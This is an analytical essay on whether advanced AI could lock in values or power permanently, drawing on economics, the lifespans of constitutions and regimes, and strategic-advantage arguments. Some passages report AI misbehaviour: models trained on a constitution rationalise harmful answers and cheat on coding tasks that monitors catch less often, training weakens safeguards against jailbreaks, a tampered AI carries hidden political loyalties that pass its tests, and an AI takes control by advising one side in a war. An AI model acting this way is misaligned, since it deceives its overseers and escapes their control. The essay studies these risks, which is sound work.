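The economist Robin Hanson thinks MacAskill is too quick to infer that an immortal AI would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a book review on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Software is also immortal, yet it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning could not affect. He adds that living forever does not help anyone conquer the world, since it is easy to imagine immortals competing with one another.

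Finnveden and colleagues can accept most of this. Besides immortality, they propose resets, supervision and voting, because values may not be separable from the rest of an AI's thinking. Resets are also unavailable to firms, which cannot restart their founders from a backup. The point about software is harder to answer. A program can stop working even if every bit survives, because the systems around it have changed, and a judge restored from an ancient file might have the same problem. The institution could then update the judge and risk drift, or stop the world around the judge from changing and fall behind any rival that kept developing.

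Hanson therefore puts more weight on whether one power could take over at all. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios, a very fast takeoff, seems even remotely capable of producing this, and Hanson considers that scenario unlikely. He estimates that even a power that did take over would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. This is a good objection to the word "forever", but it barely affects the case for lock-in lasting millions of years.

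Hanson also sees a danger in MacAskill's own proposals. MacAskill would like humanity to reflect for a long time on its values before it does anything irreversible, which might require institutions strong enough to restrain competition. Hanson replies that such institutions could themselves impose one set of values on everyone. If he is right, some of the work people do to prevent lock-in after transformative AI arrives could end up causing it.

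### Karnofsky's weak point

In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* (2021), Karnofsky called his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". His wider argument was that AI might make this century the most important in history. He thinks most of that argument would hold without lock-in, since people would still have only one chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

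Karnofsky's list of what has kept societies changing overlaps with Finnveden and colleagues' list but adds the wish to improve. Most modern governments do not want to freeze society, because they are supposed to make people's lives better. Karnofsky suggests that this motive could weaken once technology has advanced so far that little remains to improve.

Karnofsky makes an exception for competition between societies, which an earlier Overcoming Bias critique had emphasised. Technology could end ageing and famine without stopping one government from attacking another. He replies that whoever first automates science might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries within months, that the great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or that territory in space might be too hard to conquer, though he says he is far from confident. Competition might also make the future predictable, if it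 favoured hard-working and aggressive beings until they populated most of the galaxy.

Karnofsky also thinks a society is more likely to end up locked in the longer it lasts. A society that rejects lock-in can change its mind in any later year, while one that favours it for only a few years may be stuck with it for good. If the chance of choosing lock-in were 0.1% a year, half of societies would have chosen it after about 700 years, and nearly all after 10,000. Lock-in would then be likely eventually, but a typical society would have centuries for useful work first. Karnofsky notes that digital people might think much faster than humans, which would fit more opportunities to choose lock-in, and more useful work, into each calendar year.

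### Whether today's models keep their values

Nobody can test whether an AI's values would stay the same for a million years, but researchers have begun to test whether language models keep their values through a little more training. Most of these models are small, and their developers were not trying to make the values permanent, but the experiments still show what kind of drift an institution would have to control.

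In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, until it followed a constitution of five rules fairly well. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By 120 steps, their rate was almost as high as the original model's. When the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

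In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One decided that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". Showing the models the constitution again did not restore their refusals, which suggests that a written charter would be a weak safeguard against this kind of drift. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, automated monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by constitution-trained models. An institution that relied on AI supervisors would therefore have to look for drift that the AI justifies. It could also delete the altered model and reload the earlier one, a remedy the experiment did not test.

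Drift also occurs when nobody rewards bad behaviour. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), further training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%. The subject of the training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training for general helpfulness pushed a model's compassion for animals below that of an untrained base model. After training on code, the score did not differ significantly from the base model's. Models can also drift without further training. All the agents in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tended to drift further from their assigned goals in long tasks that required them to adapt and put them under adversarial pressure.

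Values last longer if developers instil them early. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one of which was trained on documents about its intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. That version lost much less of the behaviour during later training on unrelated material, though this was a single run. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises a theory that helps explain such results. A model's initial training uses far more data than its alignment training, so the model tends to revert towards what it learned first. On this theory, adding more alignment training at the end can even make the model revert faster. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly reports that, after initial training, the first round of fine-tuning largely set a model's values, and subsequent training on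 people's preferences changed them little.

These results give some support to the *Ability* premise, because whoever controls a model's early training can instill values that are comparatively hard to remove. But a value that is likely to survive one more round of training may still be unlikely to survive many. If it had a 99% chance of surviving each round, it would have a 37% chance of lasting through 100 rounds and a 0.004% chance of lasting through 1,000. Reloading an old version restarts the count but loses what the model has learned since. Early training can slow the drift in a model's values, but an institution that wanted its values to last for ages would still have to notice and correct the rest.

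### A dilemma for the objection

People who cite value lock-in to dismiss later safety work therefore face a dilemma. Suppose first that alignment succeeds well enough for someone to make their values permanent. They will need to test their AIs, correct drift and check each new generation of systems for as long as they want the values to last. This is alignment work after transformative AI arrives, and the lock-in would fail without it. Outsiders might have no part in it, and the values might be terrible, so the *No influence* premise could still hold for most people. The premise would be less plausible for the engineers and AIs doing the work, at least in the early years, when nobody yet knows how to keep a system stable.

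One forum commenter saw a tension between *AGI and lock-in* and the doubt, shared by many people who fear AI, that anyone will manage to align it. Finnveden replied that the argument assumes plenty of time and doesn't apply to aligning AI in a hurry, which he still considers a hard problem. If people deploy AGI widely before they solve that problem, they may not get the time afterwards. Finnveden and colleagues think the most likely result would be misaligned AIs ruling the world, and they leave open whether those AIs could keep their values stable. Even if they couldn't, humans would probably have no say in how those values changed.

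## How institutions become entrenched and how long they last

Most lasting institutions persist because people have arranged their affairs around them and would find it difficult to change those arrangements. This can happen without AI systems loyal to the institution, and the early lock-in objection sometimes relies on it. Economists have modelled how technologies become entrenched in this way, and political scientists have measured how long constitutions and regimes survive.

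### Increasing returns and switching costs

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where many people get cars at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Drivers choose sides at random at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one. Once everyone drives on the same side, offering individual drivers a little money to switch would no longer work.

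In Arthur's model, two groups of buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One group naturally prefers A and the other B. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. When neither technology has any users, buyers who prefer B get a payoff of 10 from it and 8 from A, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. At first, the lead rises and falls at random. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even the group that naturally prefers B gets a higher payoff from A, so every later buyer chooses A.

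Switching costs help keep the winner in place. The engineer George Stephenson took the standard railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured broader track, but over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's gauge. None of the original equipment is still in use, but railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so new parts have to fit old ones. A company that changed gauge on its own would also lose the benefit of running trains onto its neighbours' lines.

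The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this process often leaves people with a bad result they could have fixed. Someone who owns a better technology can sell it at a loss until enough people use it, then recover the money. They also cite studies in which the Dvorak keyboard, QWERTY's best-known rival, is at most 2% to 6% more efficient. Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee which technology will turn out better, especially when both are new. This probably applies to early AI rules, and public rules also have no owner who could profit from replacing them. But the objection holds only if the early rules are badly wrong as well as lasting, since a permanent loss of 6% would leave nearly all the value still at stake.

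### The Pólya urn

A simple model of increasing returns, the Pólya urn, starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The red share eventually settles down, but at the start every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which gives a variance of 1/12. After n draws, the average variance that remains is

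(1/12) × 2/(n + 2)

The first ten draws therefore remove, on average, five sixths of the original variance, and the next ten remove less than a tenth of it. Someone who looked only at how much variance had been removed might conclude that reformers should give up after the first few draws.

The expected result can still be changed later, but changing it takes more balls. Suppose that 75% of the balls are red and a reformer wants to cut this to 65% by adding blue ones. This takes about 2 blue balls in an urn of 12 and about 185 in an urn of 1,200. The expected final share always equals the current share, so either addition lowers the expected final share by about ten percentage points. The larger urn requires roughly a hundred times as many balls, but if AI had meanwhile given the reformer a hundred times the resources, the change would be no harder than before. The urn supports the weak objection,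 that early work achieves more per unit of effort, but not the strong one.

Arthur's market is harder to reform than this urn. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a general version in which the chance of adding a red ball can depend on the red share in almost any way. For example, each newcomer might ask three earlier adopters what they chose and copy the majority. If the red share is x, the newcomer chooses red with probability 3x² − 2x³. At 75% red, this is 84%, so red tends to gain until it has almost the whole market. If a reformer cut the share to 65%, newcomers would still choose red 72% of the time, and red would probably recover. Blue would tend to gain only if reformers pushed red below half, which would take 7 added blue balls in the urn of 12 and 601 in the urn of 1,200.

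Against this kind of entrenchment, one large campaign could succeed where ten small ones with the same combined budget might achieve nothing lasting. Franchini also describes an experiment in which people chose between two answers to each of seven questions. In one version, with 530 participants, the counts for both answers started at zero. In another, with 3,500, the experimenters gave one answer a false lead of about 110 to 10. Franchini treats the comparison as an example of how a process with some history follows a more predictable path than one that starts from nothing.

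*History Matters* points out that urn models leave out strategy, such as a firm's decision to cut prices to gain customers. Governments have much stronger means of defending their position than firms do, so their record is a better test of how long deliberate entrenchment lasts.

### How long constitutions and regimes have lasted

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. It counted a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. Using a statistical model that allows for the 192 still in force, it estimated that half of constitutions end by age 18 and that 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives 19 years as the age by which half have ended.

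If an institution's risk of ending, h, is the same every year, h can be calculated from the median lifespan. Half of constitutions survive 18 years, so (1 − h)¹⁸ = 1/2, and h is about 3.8%. At that rate, 15% of constitutions would last 50 years, which is not far from the estimate of 19%. An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, roughly 55,000 times lower than that of constitutions.

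Dictatorships have not lasted much longer. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, recorded 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They counted a regime as over when the rules about who could lead changed, so a regime continued if its dictator handed power to a close colleague. The median regime lasted 14 years. Monarchies, the most durable kind, failed at a rate of about 2% a year, which is about 29,000 times too high for a regime to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years.

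Those who argue that AGI could make institutions far more stable expect AI to remove the causes of past failures, so these figures do not refute their argument. But the figures do indicate how much of the risk AI would have to remove. If AI eliminated nine tenths of the yearly risk of failure, the median autocratic regime would last about 140 years instead of 14. For the median regime to last a million years, AI would have to eliminate all but about 1/70,000 of that risk.

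Some features of a country last longer than any one regime. More than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, and the median unbroken period of autocracy was 23 or 28 years, depending on how researchers defined it. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, survived the return to democracy, though with large amendments. Anyone estimating how long a bad arrangement might last therefore has to ask how long the harmful feature would last, because it could far outlast the government that introduced it.

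Elkins and colleagues also found that flexible constitutions live longer. In their model, a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. Their explanation is that a president who cannot change an inconvenient rule may throw out the whole document. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have stopped Getúlio Vargas from running again in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. On this evidence, the longest-lasting institutions tend to be ones whose contents people can still change.

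### When AI can replace soldiers and officials

Rulers now need some people's consent, but AI might make that unnecessary. Elkins and colleagues describe constitutions as "parchment barriers", which restrain a president only if enough people resist together. A written text helps because everyone can see from it what counts as a violation, so each person can expect others to object too. Refusal often matters most when it comes from the people who carry out orders. In Tunisia in 2011, Zine Ben Ali fled after weeks of protests, and soldiers and civilian officials who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy.

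In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. A ruler with enough loyal AI systems would not need human soldiers to fire on crowds or human officials to run ministries. A small group could also use such systems to seize power.

The loyalty might be open, as when a president orders military AIs that obey only the president, or it might be secret. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay by the founder of Formation Research, describes someone who tampers with the training of a widely used AI system to make it favour them in political decisions. The system passes its tests because the loyalty affects its behaviour only in particular situations. Once the system is running critical infrastructure, this person takes power and uses surveillance to prevent organised opposition. The essay recommends auditing systems for hidden loyalties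 before deployment. It describes the threat as convincing but notes that there is little empirical work on AI-enabled coups.

Rulers would have a strong motive to buy loyal AI. In Geddes and colleagues' data, 69% of dictators with wide personal power faced exile, prison or death after losing office. But loyal AI soldiers would not stop members of the ruling group from falling out. In the same data, leaders lost power about twice as often as regimes did, which means insiders often removed a leader and kept the regime. If several people shared control of an AI army, each would have reason to worry about whom it would obey in a dispute.

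The same technology could also strengthen the check on rulers. If governments built military and police AIs to enforce a constitution, as in MacAskill's example, the army would refuse every time a president ordered a coup. Much would then depend on who decided which orders the systems should refuse and who tested whether they did. Armies that bought AI after transformative systems arrived would still need people to do this work, at least until someone had secured exclusive control.

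### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruling group would not need to achieve all this at once. If it reached MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", each term in secure control would let it secure another term twice as long. If the first term lasted 10 years, 17 successful terms would total more than a million years. To have an even chance of completing all 17, the group would need an average success rate of 96% per term.

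The first term would already be difficult. A regime with the historical median life of 14 years has a 39% chance of falling within ten years, nearly ten times the 4% that the chain allows. After that, the yearly risk would have to halve with every term, reaching about 1 in 16 million in the last. If the leaders managed five terms, or 310 years, and then could not reduce the risk further, it would stay at about 1 in 3,900 a year, and their regime would typically last another 2,700 years. That would be terrible for anyone living under a tyranny, but it would fall far short of the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind.

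To escape fully, leaders would need to reduce the chance of failure per term as well as per year. If that chance were 10% in the first term and halved each term after that, they would have an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill doesn't give a reason to expect this exact pattern, but AI could plausibly help produce it by removing one source of risk after another. The pattern would break if some risk stayed the same each year, or if a measure against one threat created another. For example, surveillance cameras make a rebellion less likely but give hackers more to exploit.

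The leaders would also have to keep wanting power. MacAskill expects many of them to, because power helps with almost any goal, and giving it up might let a fascist or someone else they fear take over. During very rapid technological change, they would have good reasons for temporary controls, such as surveillance to stop people making biological weapons. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later choose to give up power, but he thinks a chain of events like this could begin today, before the technology for permanent rule exists.

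His historical examples are better evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves than that they succeed. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. Pol Pot's regime in Cambodia fell to a Vietnamese invasion after less than four years. His clearest example of success is the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Destroying a rival set of values for good may be much easier than preserving one's own, because the destruction needs to succeed only once.

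Gradual entrenchment would leave time for other people to act. In the 17-term chain that starts with a 50% chance of lasting a million years, leaders who had completed five terms, or three centuries, would have raised that chance to only 61%. Most of the risk to their rule would still lie ahead. But their opponents might not be able to bring them down, because a regime that had survived that long would presumably have become good at stopping opponents.

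### How the first AI rules have fared

Governments and companies have already written rules for advanced AI, and so far they have changed them quickly. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, were due to apply two years later. The European Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The amendment postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association.

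The amendment also made parts of the law stricter. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement.

Companies have revised their rules too. In January 2026, *Claude's new constitution* from Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles for the company's AI model with a document that explains the reasons behind them, though it kept some firm rules for high-stakes cases. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values and cut much of its detailed guidance on style.

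None of these rules became too entrenched to change, and European lawmakers rewrote some of theirs before anyone had to obey them. This is mild evidence against the idea that whatever people write first will last. But the evidence covers only about two years, when the people who wrote the rules were still willing and able to revise them. The changes also left much in place. The AI Act still has a separate category for high-risk systems, and firms that have spent money preparing for it may now prefer to keep it. Amendments may help the law as a whole survive, as with constitutions.

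Outsiders' chances of influencing the next revision vary widely. Companies can rewrite their own documents without anyone else's agreement, while changes to the AI Act need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. A policy researcher who starts in early 2027 will still have most of a year to argue about the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems before they apply.

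## Whether an early lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage

European lawmakers could rewrite their AI rules because nobody had the power to stop them. But many people who accept the early lock-in objection think that whoever is ahead when transformative AI arrives will soon be able to overrule everyone else, and could then lock in the future much faster than institutions become entrenched.

### Having an advantage, using it and fixing the future

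The holder of a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, could dominate the whole world but would not have to. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, therefore asks separately whether one project will gain such an advantage and whether it will use it to form a singleton. The early lock-in objection also depends on the singleton making its choices last. If each of these three steps had a 60% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all three would be about 22%.

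Very capable AI doesn't guarantee anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Grace points out that the copies of one AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity while working for many different owners, none of whom would then have such an advantage. New technologies usually spread in this way.

In Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff makes a decisive advantage more likely. In his historical examples, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next one. If takeoff lasted a week, the leader would finish before a project six months behind had started its own takeoff. If it lasted ten years, the two projects would go through most of it at the same time.

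Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote a reply for Grace's guide, doubts that a small group could get far enough ahead. Inventors usually sell or lease a new technology because it is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a team with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump, so his argument is weaker against the largest projects.

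However, the leader might not have to outproduce everyone else. One of Grace's readers cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Other readers answered that disease and many local allies also helped the Spaniards, so their technology may not have been decisive by itself. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans and ending up in charge.

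### The American nuclear monopoly

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often compare superintelligence with the first nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American nuclear monopoly from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The United States did not take over the world in those four years, even though it alone had by far the most powerful weapon.

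People disagree about whether the United States could have stopped the Soviet Union from developing a bomb. A participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, thinks it "probably had a decisive advantage" and could have done so. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan to drop 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet urban centres at a time when the United States had nine, a number the planners did not know. The small stockpile is weaker evidence against a decisive advantage than it looks, though, because a government that intended to attack would probably have built more bombs. One of Grace's readers said that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to an attack by overrunning the rest of Europe.

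Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, names the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell as supporters of preventive war. According to Gentile, the idea became widespread, but leaders often spoke about it cryptically because Americans believed their country should never strike first.

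The US government did try to turn its nuclear monopoly into a permanent arrangement that other countries would agree to. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have handed its nuclear capacity to an international agency, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. Stalin refused because he expected the United States and its allies to outvote him.

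The case is a problem for the early lock-in objection either way. If the advantage was decisive, its holder declined to use it, which counts against the *Use* premise. If it wasn't decisive, then even a four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world was not enough for domination. In that case, though, the holder's restraint would be weak evidence of what a government would do if it were confident of winning.

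Dialogue Review summarises several reasons Bostrom gives why an AI might be less restrained. One is that it might accept risks a government would not. A government that controls half of what it wants will rarely stake everything on a 60% chance of getting the other half, but an AI that valued resources in strict proportion to their quantity would prefer a 60% chance of everything to a certain half. Human conspirators also have to worry that their own side will split, while a single AI might not. Finally, a first strike in the 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people, whereas advanced technology might let its owner disarm every other country without killing anyone.

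The first two reasons apply only to an AI acting on its own goals, because officials of a government that controlled an AI would still be afraid of losing and could still quarrel among themselves. The third reason applies to governments as well, which makes it more worrying. Much of the restraint of the 1940s may have come from the losses an attack would have involved, and advanced AI could reduce those losses. However, Kokotajlo (2019) suggests in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that people who had aligned their AI might decline to take over the world, and might use their lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

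### Kokotajlo's argument from a lead of a few months

Christiano expects the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people infer from this kind of gradual change that no project could pull decisively ahead. Kokotajlo accepted the premise but thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff.

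He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He imagines sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910, or a modern air force against the planes of 30 years before. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of about that length.

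In Kokotajlo's model, a project can keep its lead while making only a small part of the world's progress. Every project can use all public discoveries, so the one with the most private discoveries has the most to work with. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people would still do the leaking and spying. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its industrial inventions secret, but secrecy is much harder for an entire economy than for one company. He also thought investors would support a leading project for years without profits, so it would not have to sell its secrets to survive.

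Rivals might combine against the leader. Kokotajlo replied that coalitions to share AI research would be harder to organise than trade embargoes, since the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. If so, his conclusion still holds but is less alarming, because a broad coalition would have to satisfy many members before it could impose anything on the world.

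### The mistake and what survives it

Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of his argument about a year and a half later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 100 private ideas is one year ahead if its rivals discover 100 ideas a year. If they speed up to 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead.

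| | Before progress speeds up | After a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas discovered per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| A 100-idea lead, in time | 1 year | About 5 weeks |
| Lead needed for a decisive advantage, in time | 30 years | 3 years |
| Lead needed for a decisive advantage, in ideas | 3,000 | 3,000 |

In this example, the project has one-thirtieth of the lead it needs both before and after the speed-up. The original argument reduced the required lead from 30 years to 3 but left the project's actual lead at one year, which made the project seem ten times closer to a decisive advantage than it was.

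A leader that discovered most of its ideas itself could avoid this. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly. Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

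He now sees a strong automatic force against a decisive advantage whenever many projects share in the takeoff. But he still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff, and that leads of this length are reasonably common today. He also thinks that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. The corporation might gain control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, without having to defeat it in a war. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

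The claim about 30-year leads is an informed guess, as Kokotajlo admits when he writes that he is no historian. The correction is more reliable because it is simple arithmetic. It also gives people something to measure, which is how much of a leading project's progress depends on discoveries its rivals can also use.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. His argument depends on accelerating growth. If two economies both grow at 3% a year, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. But once AI can do all work, including physical work, an economy can use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which produce more output. A larger economy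 could then grow faster and widen its lead.

Davidson describes an economy of this kind with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k controls how quickly growth speeds up. The growth rate is kY, so doubling the economy's size doubles its growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
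|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow at some point. If both economies had to stop growing at a size of 100, the larger one would get there in year 49 and the smaller one would catch up in year 99. The leader would have 50 years to use its lead, but growth alone would not make that lead permanent.

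Davidson thinks the leading country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest while it was ahead would keep most of the available energy even after others caught up in technology. A country with 90% of world output might get 90% of these resources just by taking a share proportional to its output. He is unsure whether a country with 60% could take nearly all of them.

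### Four objections to the growth argument

Countries trade, so a bloc of countries can grow as if it were one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest alone. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give a country that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. He is presumably multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of world output, since a 25% share cannot itself grow eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

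Another problem is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would take a long time to learn to build those machines itself. Davidson imagines that an end to trade would cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the American share unchanged. He thinks the leader would soon recover once economies were doubling every year or faster. This assumption favors the leader, because a country that stops trading might lose more than countries that still trade with one another. But the leader could end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

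Davidson himself finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying is usually easier than inventing, which is why Japan and China could grow faster than the United States for decades. In his example, American AI systems show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. American companies compete for this business because most of the world's workers and machines are abroad. To stop this spread of technology, the US government would have to block profitable sales and make both its own citizens and democratic allies poorer. Davidson considers this most likely if a small group had seized power in a coup, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to stay ahead of authoritarian countries.

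Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson in an online discussion. He argued that if one country were innovating at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart its products and learn how to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. He added that spying would get harder once AIs had replaced the human researchers who now know the secrets. Davidson answered that engineers abroad would have advanced AI as well, which should speed up copying about as much as inventing. Kokotajlo then argued that AI six months behind the leader's would be far too slow, and that the leader might sabotage its rivals before they caught up. Both agreed that the answer depends on whether other countries would get comparable AI in time.

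This reply is consistent with Kokotajlo's retraction, in which faster progress shortens leads, because the effect depends on who makes the discoveries. A leader's advantage in time shrinks as progress speeds up if most progress is public, but it can last if the leader's own AIs do most of the research and the leader keeps the results secret.

The fourth objection is that the first bloc would set a precedent for its own members to split. If 51 of 100 equally rich people could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a national government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

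Davidson also considers whether one company could come to own more productive physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of it. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He thinks this is unlikely, and had estimated that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if nobody else's capital grew. He later became more open to the idea, because the company might begin this growth after a burst of software progress had already given it much better AI.

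A country that outgrew the rest of the world might still be unable to dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but North Korea can still deter the United States with nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a large enough technological lead would probably let the leader disable those weapons eventually. He might be right, but his growth model doesn't cover that additional step.

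This route to dominance makes the *Use* premise more plausible in one respect. American leaders in the 1940s could not use their advantage without striking first, while a country that outgrew the others would not have to attack anyone. It would, however, have to keep turning down profitable trade, possibly for years, and many companies and voters would have reason to object.

### RAND's model of two economies

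Davidson's equation leaves out the copying that he considers so important. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, includes it in a model for RAND, an American policy research organisation. The model has a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely they use it (z) and in computing hardware (h). All the gaps are logarithms, so zero means that the two are level and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Once the leader's initial advantage has faded, the gaps change as follows, with the letters for the constants changed here for simplicity:

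dx/dt = ax + pz

dz/dt = qx − bz − s × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = my − ch

Each equation gives the yearly change in one gap. If a is positive, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. If a is negative, the follower gradually catches up by copying. The constant p measures how much AI improves through use, and q measures how much better AI increases use. Leads in use and hardware fade at rates b and c. The term with s slows the spread of AI when the leader lacks the hardware to run it. In that case, AI also improves only through the use that the hardware can support. The income gap is y, and m measures how much extra income goes into new hardware.

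A lead can therefore grow even if the follower is good at copying. When hardware is plentiful and a is negative, the lead grows if p × q is greater than b times the size of a. In one of Sytsma's examples, p and q are both 0.9 and leads in quality and use fade at a rate of 0.2. The gap widens because p × q is 0.81, while b times the size of a is only 0.04. In another, p is 0.05, q is 0.1 and both leads fade at 0.25, so the follower catches up because the first product is 0.005 and the second is 0.0625. When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on more hardware.

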